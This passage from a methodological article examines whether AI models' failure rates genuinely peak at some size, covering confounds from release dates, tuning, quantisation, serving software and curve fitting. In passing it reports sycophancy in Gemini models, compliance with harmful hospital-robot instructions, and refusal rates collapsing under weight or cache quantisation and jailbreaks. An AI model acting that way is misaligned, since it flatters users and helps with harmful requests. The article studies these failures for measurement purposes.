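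The evidence for the improvement in 3.0 is weaker than the evidence for the problem in 2.5. The 3.0 gap is less than a tenth of a point, and the Pro score combines two variants, Pro Preview (1.42) and Pro Low (1.50). On demands for praise without added instructions, both 3.0 Pro variants were still clearly more sycophantic than Flash, so the reversal doesn't extend to the most problematic type of prompt. Keough also acknowledges that reusing the same prompts across models and instructions made his confidence intervals about 2.3 times too narrow.

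Calling this a size effect assumes that Pro is the larger model. Google doesn't publish parameter counts for Gemini models, so the only evidence for this is Pro's place in the product range.

### Estimating size and release date together

With enough models, a regression can estimate the effects of size and date at the same time. Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, gave 72 models 270 harmful instructions for a simulated hospital robot, such as ignoring an emergency alarm. A failure was a response that broke at least one principle of medical ethics, according to an AI judge. For 45 open-weight models from four families, they fitted

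failure rate = 0.692 − 0.105 × size − 0.130 × date,

with an adjustment for each family. Size is the logarithm of the parameter count, and both predictors are in standard deviations from their average. A model one standard deviation larger than average, but with an average release date, would have a failure rate 10.5 points lower (95% interval 5.5 to 15.4). One standard deviation newer at the same size would mean 13.0 points lower (8.5 to 17.6).

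The regression can separate the two effects only if the data include models of similar size from different dates, and models of different sizes from similar dates. If size and date have a correlation of r, the standard error of each effect grows by a factor of

1 / √(1 − r²).

The factor is 1.15 at r = 0.5 and 2.3 at r = 0.9, and no estimate is possible at r = 1. The correlation among these 45 models was probably modest, since the standard errors of 0.025 and 0.023 are close to the roughly 0.022 expected with unrelated predictors.

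A sweep of one family rarely lets you separate the effect of release date from that of size. The three Llama 3.1 models came out together, so date can't explain their differences, but you also can't use them to estimate its effect. If you add Llama 3.2 at 1B and 3B, every small model is newer than every large one, and a regression could attribute the same difference to either size or date.

Even when size and release date vary separately, date only stands in for whatever the developer changed between releases, so it can't show whether new data, new fine-tuning or a new teacher model made the difference. The regression also fits a straight line to size, so it could not have found a peak. To look for one, a researcher would have to add a squared size term or estimate the failure rate at each size separately.

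The predictions are imprecise for individual models, with a residual standard deviation of about 15 points, which is larger than either effect. Nakao and Takemoto found almost no remaining difference between families after accounting for size and date, but they caution that four families are too few to settle this.

In Nakao and Takemoto's study, medical fine-tuning raised the failure rate of Gemma 3 at 4B but lowered it at 27B, so even fine-tuning for the same purpose can change the slope of a size curve. They also turned off reasoning wherever they could, but it can't be turned off in Gemini Pro models, so comparing Flash with Pro in their data would mix the effects of size and reasoning mode.

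### Tuning at one size

A researcher who trains or adjusts the models can create a best size by accident. Suppose a method could reach a 20% failure rate at every size, but the best amount of training data is 100 million tokens for a small model, 300 million for a middle one and 900 million for a large one. Suppose too that the failure rate follows

failure rate = 20% + 40 × (log₁₀(amount used / best amount))² points.

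If the researcher finds the best amount for the middle model and uses it for every model, the amount will be off by a factor of three for the small and large ones. In this invented example, those two models fail about 29% of the time and the middle one fails 20% of the time. The dip in the middle comes entirely from tuning.

Something similar may have happened in an experiment on NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 family. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tried to stop a model from becoming broadly harmful after fine-tuning on dangerous advice. Before fine-tuning, they trained it on documents stating that unsafe behaviour belongs only in a context marked by a new token. They then fine-tuned it on the advice in that context and tested it without the token.

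At 120B, the method cut the rate of harmful answers from 49% to 21% on the same kind of advice and from 41% to 17% on other tests. It was ineffective at 30B, and at 550B it helped on the other tests but made no notable difference on the advice. A plot of the benefit against size would peak at 120B, where O'Brien and colleagues chose their settings.

O'Brien and colleagues varied the amount of data only at 120B. Of the nine amounts they tried, 300 million tokens gave the lowest failure rates (26% on the advice tests and 19% on the others). With 1.8 billion tokens, these rose to 38% and 26%. If the best amount is different at 30B or 550B, those models were at a disadvantage. They conclude that settings that work at one size may not carry over to another. Unless the other two sizes are tuned too, nobody can tell how much of the difference between sizes comes from poor settings and how much from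 size itself.

Tuning a test can produce a peak in failures, instead of a dip, only if the researcher tunes it to make a middle size fail. If someone rewrites trap questions until the 8B model gets them wrong, the 8B may fail most often simply because the test was built around its weaknesses. Researchers can avoid this by tuning equally hard at every size, or by developing the questions on a different model family.

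### Hosted models that change under the same name

Testers can't inspect the weights of a model hosted on the developer's servers, and the developer may change the version without changing the name. Google's Gemma 3 report includes a leaderboard entry for "ChatGPT-4o-latest (2025-01-29)", where only the date in brackets shows which version people rated. Nakao and Takemoto give dated identifiers, such as gpt-5.4-2026-03-05, for the OpenAI models they used to build and score their test, which makes their work easier to repeat.

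In a size sweep, an unannounced model update matters most if it happens after some sizes have been tested and before others. Keough collected his responses from late October 2025 to 1 January 2026. If a researcher tests the small model in the first week and the large one in the last, the effect of any update in between looks like an effect of size. The judge model that scores the responses can also change. Keough's code could switch permanently to another judge when it ran out of quota, and one of his scripts named a third. He kept no record of which judge scored each response. He checked the scores for signs of a switch and found none, but calls this weak evidence.

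Software labels cause the same trouble with open-weight models. At temperature zero, Roig got a fabrication rate of 14.38% for DeepSeek V3.1 on one type of chip and 6.35% on another. He suspects the serving software caused the difference, because one set of servers used a version from October 2025 and the other used whatever version was labelled "latest" in December.

Researchers can use dated identifiers where the developer offers them, and log the model name and time with every response. Testing all the sizes in mixed order over a few days makes an update less likely to affect only one of them. Researchers can also ask every model the same small set of questions at the start and end of the sweep. If one model's failure rate on those questions shifts by more than its usual run-to-run variation, its results may come from two different versions, and that size needs retesting.

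## Do the sizes differ in quantisation or serving?

Two researchers can test different versions of the same model release if one of them runs a compressed copy. Researchers mostly compress models to fit them into memory, so the largest model in a sweep is the most likely to be compressed. The serving software and its limits on time and length can also differ between sizes.

### How quantisation works

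Developers usually release weights at 16 bits each. Quantisation replaces each weight with the nearest value on a coarser grid, which has sixteen values at 4 bits. The software divides the weights into blocks and gives each block its own scale factor so that the grid fits its weights.

In an invented block of four weights, the largest is 0.70. A 4-bit grid runs from −8 to 7, so the scale factor is 0.70 / 7 = 0.10. The software divides each weight by 0.10, rounds the result to a whole number and stores it. When the model runs, the software multiplies the stored number by 0.10.

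| Original weight | Divided by 0.10 | Stored | Restored | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 7.0 | 7 | 0.70 | 0 |
| −0.33 | −3.3 | −3 | −0.30 | +0.03 |
| 0.12 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| 0.04 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.00 | −0.04 |

If the first weight were 2.80, the scale factor would be 0.40 and the last two weights would both round to zero. One large weight makes the grid coarser for its whole block, which is why real formats use small blocks. At 8 bits the grid has 256 values, and no error in the original block would exceed 0.003.

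The scale factors take up space too. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) used a common 4-bit format with blocks of 64 weights, which comes to 4.5 bits per weight, or 5.0 with blocks of 32. Other formats keep the more sensitive parts of a model at higher precision, or use sample text to choose the rounding. Many different copies of the same model can therefore be called "4-bit".

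### Why precision changes with size

The memory that the weights need is

gigabytes = parameters in billions × bits per weight / 8.

| Model | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 16 GB | 8 GB | 4 GB |
| 70B | 140 GB | 70 GB | 35 GB |

Scale factors add a little to the quantised figures, and the model also needs working memory for the text it is processing. A single 80 GB card can run the 8B at 16 bits, but it can run the 70B only at 4 bits, or at 8 with little room to spare. Someone with one such card would naturally run the small model at 16 bits and the large one at 4.

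Even a study of quantisation can end up with baselines at different precisions. Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak (2026), in *Saying, Not Knowing*, compared quantised models with the originals on graphics cards with at most 16 GB of memory. For most models the baseline was a 16-bit copy, but the 14B member of one family had to start from a 6-bit copy and the 7B member of another from an 8-bit one. They also note that Ollama, a popular program for running models on personal computers, downloads 4-bit copies of several models by default, so a researcher may use low precision without choosing it.

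The next table shows what this can do to a curve. All the failure rates are invented.

| Sweep | 8B | 32B | 70B | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, all at 16 bits | 20% | 30% | 24% | rises, then falls |
| A, with the 70B at 4 bits | 20% | 30% | 32% | only rises |
| B, all at 16 bits | 34% | 30% | 22% | only falls |
| B, with the 32B at 4 bits | 34% | 37% | 22% | rises, then falls |
| C, all at 16 bits | 20% | 28% | 33% | only rises |
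| C, with the 70B at 4 bits | 20% | 28% | 24% | rises, then falls |

In sweep A, an 8-point quantisation penalty on the largest model hides a real peak. A penalty can create a false peak only if it affects the middle model, as in sweep B. This could happen if the researcher runs a quantised 32B on their own card and pays a company to host the 70B at 16 bits. In sweep C, quantisation makes the largest model fail less often.

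Sweep C is plausible because a quantised model can decline more often. In *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*, Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025) asked models to write short biographies. Llama 3.1 70B made no checkable claim in 29% of its responses at 16 bits and 52% in BNB-nf4, a 4-bit format. Their scoring counted these responses as errors, but a test that counted only false statements might have shown an improvement at 4 bits.

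### What 8 bits costs

Roig tested Qwen3 235B both as released and in FP8, an 8-bit format. The rates below are the share of trap questions on which each version fabricated an answer, at temperature zero with 32,000 tokens of documents.

| Hardware | As released | FP8 |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H200 | 22.82% | 25.25% |
| AMD MI300X | 20.24% | 24.31% |

The FP8 copy did worse on both platforms, by 2.4 and 4.1 points. But the 2.4-point gap is based on the average of the two H200 servers, which themselves differed by 2.4 points on the same model. When Roig took the lowest rate at any temperature, the FP8 copy was 3.5 points worse at 32,000 tokens and very slightly better at 128,000 and 200,000. The true penalty could be a few points or nothing. Even 4 points would be far too small to explain the fall from 70B to 405B in Llama 3.1, but it could easily produce or erase a bump like Gemma 3's.

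Roig concludes that the hardware itself doesn't matter, and overall accuracy differed by only 0.58 points on average between the two platforms. A low failure rate is more sensitive in relative terms. GLM 4.5 Air fabricated on 5.70% of trap questions on one platform and 3.37% on the other. A researcher who ran neighbouring sizes on different platforms could mistake such a difference for an effect of size.

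Mekala and colleagues found average losses of less than one point for both of their 8-bit formats, across five models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families. But in at least one case the loss was much larger. Llama 3.1 70B lost 11.1 points at 8 bits on a test of claims about whole novels.

### Whether small models lose more

Quantising below 8 bits usually reduces accuracy more in smaller models. In *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025), going from 8 to 4 bits raised the failure rate of Qwen2.5 32B from 26.9% to 27.3%, and that of Qwen2.5 0.5B from 78.7% to 87.2% (converted from accuracies). *Towards Reasoning Ability of Small Language Models* (2025) describes the same pattern in the Qwen2.5 family.

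Singh and colleagues provide the most detailed comparison within families. They asked 27 models of up to 14B parameters to define 429 rare English words, at precisions down to about 2.6 bits per weight. Six families had several sizes that shared a tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens). In each, they compared the smallest and largest models at the lowest precision common to all members. The larger model lost a smaller share of its correct definitions in five of the six families. It did not in the sixth, but the difference there was less than half a point.

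They caution that they had no information on how much data or compute went into each size. The largest models in two families are also mixture-of-experts models, unlike the smaller ones, and two models had baselines that were already quantised, which understates their losses. The amount of training is a particularly difficult confound because developers often train small models on more text per parameter, as Google did with Gemma 3. If heavy training makes a model harder to compress, that would look like an effect of size when released models are compared.

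The results for Qwen2.5 also show that using the same precision for every size isn't always enough. The table gives the share of the 429 words that each model failed to define, converted from accuracy.

| Qwen2.5 | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 32% | 13% | 11% | 10% |
| About 2.6 bits | 46% | 71% | 100% | 13% |

At 16 bits the failure rate only falls as the models get larger. At the lowest precision it has a very large peak at 3B, although every model is in the same format. The 3B copy was broken and produced strings of digits and fragments of mixed scripts. Singh and colleagues can't tell whether the conversion went wrong or the model can't work at that precision. Without the 3B model there is still a peak, at 1.5B, so the peak doesn't depend on this one file.

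The provider of the model file also matters. Singh and colleagues tested copies of Llama 3.2 1B from two providers. At the lowest precision, one copy's failure rate had risen from 18% to 68% of the words, and the other's from 16% to 52%. Taking different sizes from different providers therefore adds another confound.

Larger models can also lose more from quantisation. Mekala and colleagues report a 32-point drop for Llama 3.1 70B under BNB-nf4 and a 0.6-point gain for the 8B. On a multilingual search task, the 70B dropped by 59 points, while Qwen2.5 72B gained slightly. They describe BNB-nf4 as the default 4-bit option in widely used software. *Quantization Effects on Bangla Language Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026) also found the heaviest losses in the largest model tested, GPT-OSS-20B. However, the paper acknowledges that this model came from a different family and used a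 different format from the others.

The safest generalisation is that the damage at a given number of bits depends on the model's size, the method and the type of task (*Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models*, 2026). There is no standard penalty that a researcher could subtract from the largest model's failure rate.

### Refusals can change while ability doesn't

Most people who check a quantised model test its ability, which is a poor guide to failures such as complying with harmful requests. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested six models in several formats. Two 4-bit methods, AWQ and GPTQ, lowered the refusal rate of Llama 3.2 1B by 62 and 68 points respectively, while a standard measure of answer quality went up. The refusal rate of the 3B fell by 23 and 21 points. With GPTQ, compression alone would therefore change the gap between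 these two sizes by about 47 points. Another 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, changed the refusal rate by no more than 3 points on any of the six models, according to an AI judge.

*The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) gives a milder example. Quantising Qwen2.5 7B to 4 bits lowered its refusal rate on harmful medical requests from 37.3% to 30.7%, although its accuracy on medical questions held up better than any other model's in the study.

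The direction of the change isn't predictable either. Kaya studied three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. At 4 bits, one became more likely to continue a harmful reply that the researcher had started for it. Another, Llama 3.2 3B, became less likely to comply with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). The third showed no significant change. Kadadekar had found that the same Llama model refused less often after compression, though with different methods and requests.

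To find out why, Kaya added random errors of the same overall size as the rounding errors. On average these had almost no effect, while scaling the real rounding errors up or down changed the behaviour roughly in proportion. The result therefore depends on the particular errors in one copy, and the number of bits isn't enough to predict it.

Servers can quantise the key-value cache as well as the weights. The cache stores intermediate results so that the model doesn't have to reprocess earlier text, and it takes more memory as the prompt gets longer. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B failed to refuse 34.7% of 320 harmful prompts with the normal cache, 35.0% with a 4-bit cache, 23.4% with a 3-bit cache and 65.3% with a 2-bit cache. A researcher fitting a large model onto a small machine may compress the cache for that model only, so the table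 of models needs a column for cache precision as well as weight precision.

### Software versions and cut-off answers

Serving software can change a failure rate even when the weights are identical. Roig suspects this happened with DeepSeek V3.1, partly because the model's fabrication rate on MI300X servers was identical at three temperatures. On H200 servers, where the model fabricated less, the rate rose with temperature, as expected. The anomaly disappeared with longer documents. Roig also recalls earlier, informal measurements in which the H200 did worse, and says that difference vanished once the servers ran the same software version. This is suggestive, but he didn't rerun the published comparison with matched versions.

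In a size sweep, the software can easily vary with model size. A researcher might run the small models in Ollama on a laptop, the middle one in server software at a university, and the largest through a hosting company that doesn't disclose its settings.

Limits on output length also affect sizes differently. Llama 3.1 8B's rate of runaway responses at 128,000 tokens fell from 14% at temperature zero to 2% at temperature 1.0. These responses usually came from the model repeating itself, and some randomness lets a model escape from a loop. Neither the 70B nor the 405B is among the ten models listed as most affected. Using temperature zero for every size is therefore not a fair comparison in this family, because it harms the smallest model most.

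A short token limit can make a model look safer than it is if the harmful part of its answer comes late. Kaya capped replies at 128 tokens, and many of them opened like a refusal, began to comply and then stopped at the cap. The AI judge and the human labels disagreed on 28% of the replies that were cut off, compared with 13% of the others. Gemma 3 27B sometimes gives an ethical warning before complying in full, so a tight cap could cut the reply off after the warning. If larger models do this more often, the cap would make the measured failure rate fall at the large end of the curve.

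### Empty replies

Sometimes a model returns an empty reply. Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026), in *GIM*, counted these replies on 820 reasoning problems, with five attempts per problem for most models. Across 53 combinations of model and reasoning setting, the share of empty replies ranged from 0% to about 13%, with a median of 1.1%.

The empty replies came mainly from two groups of models. Models with the largest reasoning budgets hit time-outs, server errors and length limits, and a few lost 8% to 13% of their attempts. Very small or heavily quantised models lost a similar share because their output collapsed. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that quantisation made models fail to answer more often.

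In a size sweep, these groups could well be at opposite ends of the curve. The next table uses invented numbers to show the consequence for three models that have the same failure rate when they reply.

| | Small | Middle | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty replies | 12% | 1% | 10% |
| Failure rate among actual replies | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Failure rate, counting empty replies as successes | 26.4% | 29.7% | 27.0% |
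| Failure rate, counting empty replies as failures | 38.4% | 30.7% | 37.0% |

A fabrication test might well count an empty reply as a success, since it contains nothing false, and so show a small false peak in the success rate. A test that requires a correct answer would count the same reply as a failure and show a valley.

Patel and colleagues retried failed requests, ran a second pass later, and treated any replies still empty as missing. GPT-5.4's results illustrate why. When they raised its reasoning budget from high to very high, its average score fell from 0.620 to 0.616 because it returned more empty replies. Once they treated those replies as missing, the very high setting scored slightly higher.

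This works better for them than it would in an ordinary sweep, because their statistical model estimates each problem's difficulty and adjusts for which problems a model missed. A plain failure rate has no such adjustment. Patel and colleagues found that harder problems use more tokens, so time-outs probably fall on the hardest problems, and leaving out the time-outs would make the largest model look better than it is. Treating collapsed output as missing is also questionable when the model itself is the cause, because its users would get nothing either.

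For each size, a researcher can report the share of empty replies and calculate two failure rates, one counting all empty replies as successes and the other counting them all as failures. If the middle model's lower rate is above both neighbours' higher rates, empty replies can't explain the peak.

### One precision, or one size at two precisions

The best remedy is to run every size at the same precision, with the same format, provider and software version. If the models don't fit in memory at 16 bits, 8 bits for all sizes is a reasonable second choice, because its average effects are small. At 4 bits and below, the same precision can harm some sizes more than others, as it did with Qwen2.5, so a curve measured on the quantised models may not hold for the originals.

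If the largest model can't run even at 8 bits, the researcher can run at least one size at both precisions and measure the difference. Both copies should answer the same items to allow a paired comparison. Individual answers will change even if quantisation has no overall effect. In Kaya's tests, 8-bit copies changed the label on 3% to 10% of prompts while the overall rates stayed about the same. The effect should therefore be measured by the difference between the two rates rather than the number of changed answers.

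This second option measures the penalty at only one size and assumes it for another. The smallest model is the most convenient to run twice, but in Llama 3.1 that would have been badly misleading. A researcher who found that BNB-nf4 made no difference to the 8B would have attributed the 70B's 32-point loss to its size. Renting enough hardware to run the largest model at 16 bits on a few hundred of the items is much more informative. If its failure rate is almost the same as the quantised copy's, quantisation is unlikely to explain that end of the curve on that test, though the quantised copy could still behave differently on another type of failure.

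## Can a curve be fitted to the sizes available?

Once a peak has passed the checks for noise, training and precision, a researcher may want to fit a formula that shows where the failure rate peaks and predicts the rate at untested sizes. But most model families have only three to six sizes, and a curve with enough constants will pass through that few points whether or not it is right.

### Counting constants against sizes

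Fitting software adjusts the constants in a formula until the curve passes as close as possible to the measurements. Each constant uses up one measurement. Only the measurements left over can disagree with the formula, and their number is the residual degrees of freedom:

degrees of freedom = sizes tested − constants fitted

| Curve, with N the parameter count | Constants | Fewest sizes that can test it |
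|---|---|---|
| Power law, A / N^α | 2 | 3 |
| Power law with a floor, E + A / N^α | 3 | 4 |
| Quadratic in the logarithm of N | 3 | 4 |
| Power law with one break | 6 | 7 |
| Power law with two breaks | 9 | 10 |

Llama 3.1 has three sizes, Gemma 3 has four and Qwen3 has six dense ones. Qwen2.5 has seven, which is just enough to test a scaling law with one break.

A perfect fit can therefore mean very little. Llama 3.1's error rates on facts found in one document were 33.04%, 10.05% and 4.92%, according to Roig. A power law with a floor passes exactly through all three:

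error rate = 2.5 + 116 / N^0.64 (in percent, with N in billions)

The 2.5% floor is an unreliable estimate of the error that would remain however large the model became. Raising the 405B's error rate by one point would move the floor to 4.4%, and lowering it by one point would move it to 0.2%, with a perfect fit in both cases.

More test questions make the measured failure rate at each size more precise but don't add any sizes. If someone entered each of Roig's repeated runs as a separate measurement, the software would probably report a tiny p-value for the quadratic term because it would have dozens of measurements, but they would still cover only three sizes. The p-value would be evidence that these three models differ, which is a much weaker claim than that failure follows a quadratic in size.

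### Three fits to the Llama 3.1 peak

Llama 3.1's lowest fabrication rates at 32,000 tokens were 39.98% at 8B, 49.50% at 70B and 26.51% at 405B. Suppose a researcher had tested only the two smaller models and fitted a power law. On a plot with logarithms on both axes, a power law is a straight line, and its slope is

ln(49.50 / 39.98) / ln(70 / 8) = 0.2136 / 2.1691 ≈ +0.098.

Extending the line to 405B gives

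49.50 × (405 / 70)^0.098 ≈ 59%.

The measured rate is 32 points lower than the formula's prediction. Assuming that the 405B had the same rate as the 70B would have given a smaller error, 23 points.

With all three models, the best straight line has a slope of about −0.10.

| Llama 3.1 | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | 40.0% | 49.5% | 26.5% |
| Power law through all three | 45.6% | 36.9% | 31.2% |

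This line accounts for 36% of the variation in the logarithms of the rates (R² = 0.36), and its slope is far from significant (p ≈ 0.6). It also shows fabrication falling steadily with size, so a reader who saw only the line would not know that the 70B model had the highest rate of the three.

As with the pretraining loss, a power law cannot produce a hump, whatever its constants, because its slope, −αA / N^(α+1), has the same sign at every size. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) proves this for the simple power law and for three extensions that other researchers had proposed.

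A quadratic can turn, and with three constants it passes exactly through three points. Its peak is easy to find by hand. From 8B to 70B the failure rate rises by 9.52 points over 0.942 units of log₁₀ N, a slope of +10.1. From 70B to 405B it falls by 22.99 points over 0.762 units, a slope of −30.2. A quadratic has exactly these slopes at the midpoints of the two intervals, which are at log₁₀ N = 1.374 and 2.226, and its slope changes at a constant rate in between. It therefore reaches zero at

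log₁₀ N = 1.374 + 0.852 × 10.1 / (10.1 + 30.2) ≈ 1.588,

or about 39B. The full curve is

failure rate = 51.1 − 23.6 × (log₁₀ N − 1.588)².

Llama 3.1 has no 39B model. The peak's position comes from assuming that the curve is quadratic, and other reasonable choices move it.

| What the quadratic fits | Position of its peak |
|---|---|
| Rates at 32,000 tokens | 39B |
| Logarithms of the same rates | 36B |
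| Rates at 32,000 tokens, with Llama 3.3 at 70B | 28B |
| Rates at 128,000 tokens | 55B |

The same curve gives a fabrication rate of −8.5% at 1B parameters and drops below zero again beyond about 1.1 trillion. If the true curve has a single peak, the three measurements show only that it lies somewhere between 8B and 405B.

### A power law that can turn

Caballero and colleagues proposed a formula for curves that change direction, the broken neural scaling law. It joins several power laws smoothly together. With one break, it is

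failure rate = a + b × N^(−c₀) × (1 + (N / d₁)^(1/f₁))^(−c₁f₁)

- a is the limit that the rate approaches as N grows, if the curve ends by falling.
- b sets the height of the curve.
- c₀ sets the slope before the break. On log-log axes, once a is subtracted, that slope is −c₀, so a rising curve has a negative c₀.
- d₁ is the size at which the break occurs.
- c₁ is the change in slope at the break, so the slope afterwards is −(c₀ + c₁).
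- f₁ sets how gradual the break is. A value near zero makes a sharp corner.

When N is far below d₁, the last bracket is close to 1 and the formula reduces to an ordinary power law. When N is far above d₁, the bracket is close to (N / d₁)^(−c₁), which changes the line's slope. The failure rate rises and then falls only if c₀ is negative and c₁ is large enough to make c₀ + c₁ positive.

A curve with six constants can fit three points in infinitely many ways. The next table gives three exact fits to the Llama 3.1 rates. To keep the arithmetic simple, all three set the constant *a* to zero and make the break as sharp as possible.

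| Break at | Failure rate at the break | Slope before | Slope after | Prediction at 1,000B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20B | 77% | +0.72 | −0.36 | 19% |
| 100B | 51% | +0.10 | −0.47 | 17% |
| 200B | 55% | +0.10 | −1.03 | 10% |

The measurements give no reason to prefer any of these over the others. A hypothetical 20B model could fabricate answers to half the trap questions or to three quarters.

The broken law has a good record when there are enough data. Caballero and colleagues fitted it and four other formulas to the smaller-scale results on 20 language tasks, then compared their predictions at larger scales. The broken law predicted best on 75% of these tasks, and on 69% of the image tasks in the same benchmark. But those curves plot performance against the amount of training data, and a researcher can collect many points of that kind from one model design.

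*Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) reports that extrapolation is harder when model size is on the horizontal axis, because results vary more between training seeds. GPT-3 came in eight sizes, and on some tasks a fit to the seven smaller ones predicted the largest well. On many others, according to the paper, an accurate prediction would need considerably more than seven sizes. The number of breaks must also be chosen. The paper suggests holding out the largest few points and choosing the number of breaks that best predicts them, and *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) likewise describes choosing it by cross-validation. A family of four sizes has too few points to hold any out.

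A break beyond the data is even harder to predict. Caballero and colleagues trained small models on four-digit addition, where the curve bends at about 415 training examples. They could predict the rest of the curve only if the fit included runs with at least 720 examples. Even in a simulation without noise, the fit needed points from 415 upwards. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) extends the formula to several inputs at once, but the fitted points must still come close to a break before the formula can predict what follows it. So no one could have forecast the fall at 405B from the 8B and 70B alone, and a researcher with all three sizes can't rule out another rise above 405B.

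### Tests for a turning point

Two tests from the social sciences ask directly whether a curve turns. The economists Jo Thori Lind and Halvor Mehlum start from a quadratic,

failure rate = p + qx + rx²,

where x is the logarithm of size. Its slope at any x is q + 2rx. For a rise and fall, their test requires the slope to be significantly above zero at the smallest size and significantly below zero at the largest.

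The test needs scatter around the fitted curve to calculate the standard errors, and three sizes leave none. Four sizes leave one degree of freedom, so the slope at each end of the curve must be at least 6.3 standard errors from zero to pass at the 5% level. The threshold falls to 2.9 with five sizes and to 1.64 in a large sample.

A researcher could get around this by calculating the standard errors of the slopes from the sampling error of each failure rate instead of from the scatter. For Llama 3.1, the quadratic rises by 32 points per tenfold increase in size at the 8B end and falls by 48 at the 405B end, and with enough trap questions both slopes would be highly significant. But these standard errors account only for the choice of questions, so the result would again show only that these three models differ, which a direct comparison of neighbouring sizes shows without a curve.

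Many researchers use a simpler check, testing only whether r, the quadratic term, is significantly negative. That establishes curvature, but failure rates can follow a curve of this kind and still rise across all the sizes tested. The failure rates below are invented and rise at every step.

| | 1B | 2B | 4B | 8B | 16B | 32B | 64B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 10.0% | 25.0% | 32.5% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.1% | 39.5% |
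| Fitted quadratic | 11.9% | 22.8% | 31.0% | 36.7% | 39.8% | 40.2% | 38.1% |

The failure rate levels off without falling, but the fitted quadratic peaks at about 26B because a quadratic can't level off without then coming down. It still fits well (R² = 0.97), and its quadratic term is highly significant (p < 0.005). Lind and Mehlum's test also wrongly finds a peak, because the slope at 64B is 2.4 standard errors below zero and the threshold with seven sizes is 2.1. Their test is stricter than checking the quadratic term, but it still relies on the quadratic being roughly the right shape.

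The behavioural scientist Uri Simonsohn proposed the two-lines test to avoid that assumption. It splits the sizes at a break point and fits a straight line to each side. The test finds a rise and fall only if the first slope is significantly positive and the second is significantly negative. In the invented data, the second line slopes upwards wherever the break is placed, so the test correctly finds no peak.

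Fitting two separate lines requires four constants, which are a starting height, two slopes and a jump between the lines. With four sizes, the lines fit the data exactly. With five, one degree of freedom remains, and each slope must be at least 12.7 standard errors from zero to be significant in a two-sided test at the 5% level. The researcher must also choose the break point, which Simonsohn's procedure does using the data. If either side of the break has fewer than three sizes, a single unusual model can determine the line on that side.

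### How stable published fits are

Scaling-law researchers have far more points than a released family offers, but their results are still fragile. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling, of which 45 fitted a power law. Only 28 described how they did the fitting, and only 19 shared analysis code. The papers that reported the number of points behind each fit used anywhere from 4 to several hundred. The survey found no agreement on how far beyond the data a law remains accurate.

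The most famous of these laws is the one Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to their Chinchilla experiments. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) refitted it to 240 of the data points. They estimated B, the constant that sets how much loss a limited amount of data adds, at 2,085 with a standard error of 1,293, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues had 410.7. Even 240 models were too few to estimate this one constant to within a factor of two.

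Both analyses imply that developers should increase parameters and training data at about the same rate, which corresponds to an exponent near 0.5. But the original report gave this exponent an interval only about 0.001 wide. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) recovered the data from the published figure, resampled them many times and got an interval about 0.045 wide. The paper also found that an honest mistake could reproduce the narrow interval. If the software starts each refit from the original solution instead of searching again, it tends to stay near that solution, which makes the estimates look much more consistent than they are. Anyone who puts a bootstrap interval on a size curve can make the same mistake.

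A single fitted curve doesn't show how many other curves would fit the data equally well. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) found two power laws for an invented dataset whose fitting errors were both within 1% of the best possible. At 300 times the largest compute in the data, the two laws' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 74.6. On four real datasets, fits at least as good as the one from the standard procedure differed by factors of 14 to 146, partly because the standard procedure hadn't found the best fit. These are very long extrapolations, and the fits are much closer to each other within the range of the data.

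Some datasets can't separate the effects of size and data however carefully someone fits them. Take the longer law from Hoffmann and colleagues, and suppose every model trains on k tokens per parameter, so D = kN. If the two exponents are equal, then

A / N^α + B / (kN)^α = (A + B / k^α) / N^α.

The data determine only the sum in the bracket, so any split between A and B fits equally well. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026) show in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* that this problem remains when the exponents are only close, as they usually are. They trained about 1,900 small models and found that designs with varied tokens-per-parameter ratios predicted held-out models better in 97.3% of comparisons. Of 24 published designs, 13 failed their test for enough variety. They add that most of these failed narrowly, which leaves the split between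 size and data uncertain but doesn't make the fit useless.

A released family can have this problem even when its ratios vary. In Gemma 3, the correlation between the logarithms of size and training tokens is about 0.98, which would make the standard error of a size effect about five times as large as if the two were unrelated.

Tuning adds another source of scatter. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters, trying different numbers of training settings at each size and keeping the best. They saw no law with 4 settings per size, and it had not fully appeared with 16. It was clear but imprecise with 64, and accurate only with 256. Small models were much more sensitive to the settings: 7.9% of settings came close to the best achievable loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Released models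 are far larger, so they may be less affected. Still, someone who downloads a family has one version of each size and usually can't tell how well the developer tuned it. If one size had poor settings, its point lies above the curve, and a flexible formula will bend toward that point.

### A regular law over seven sizes

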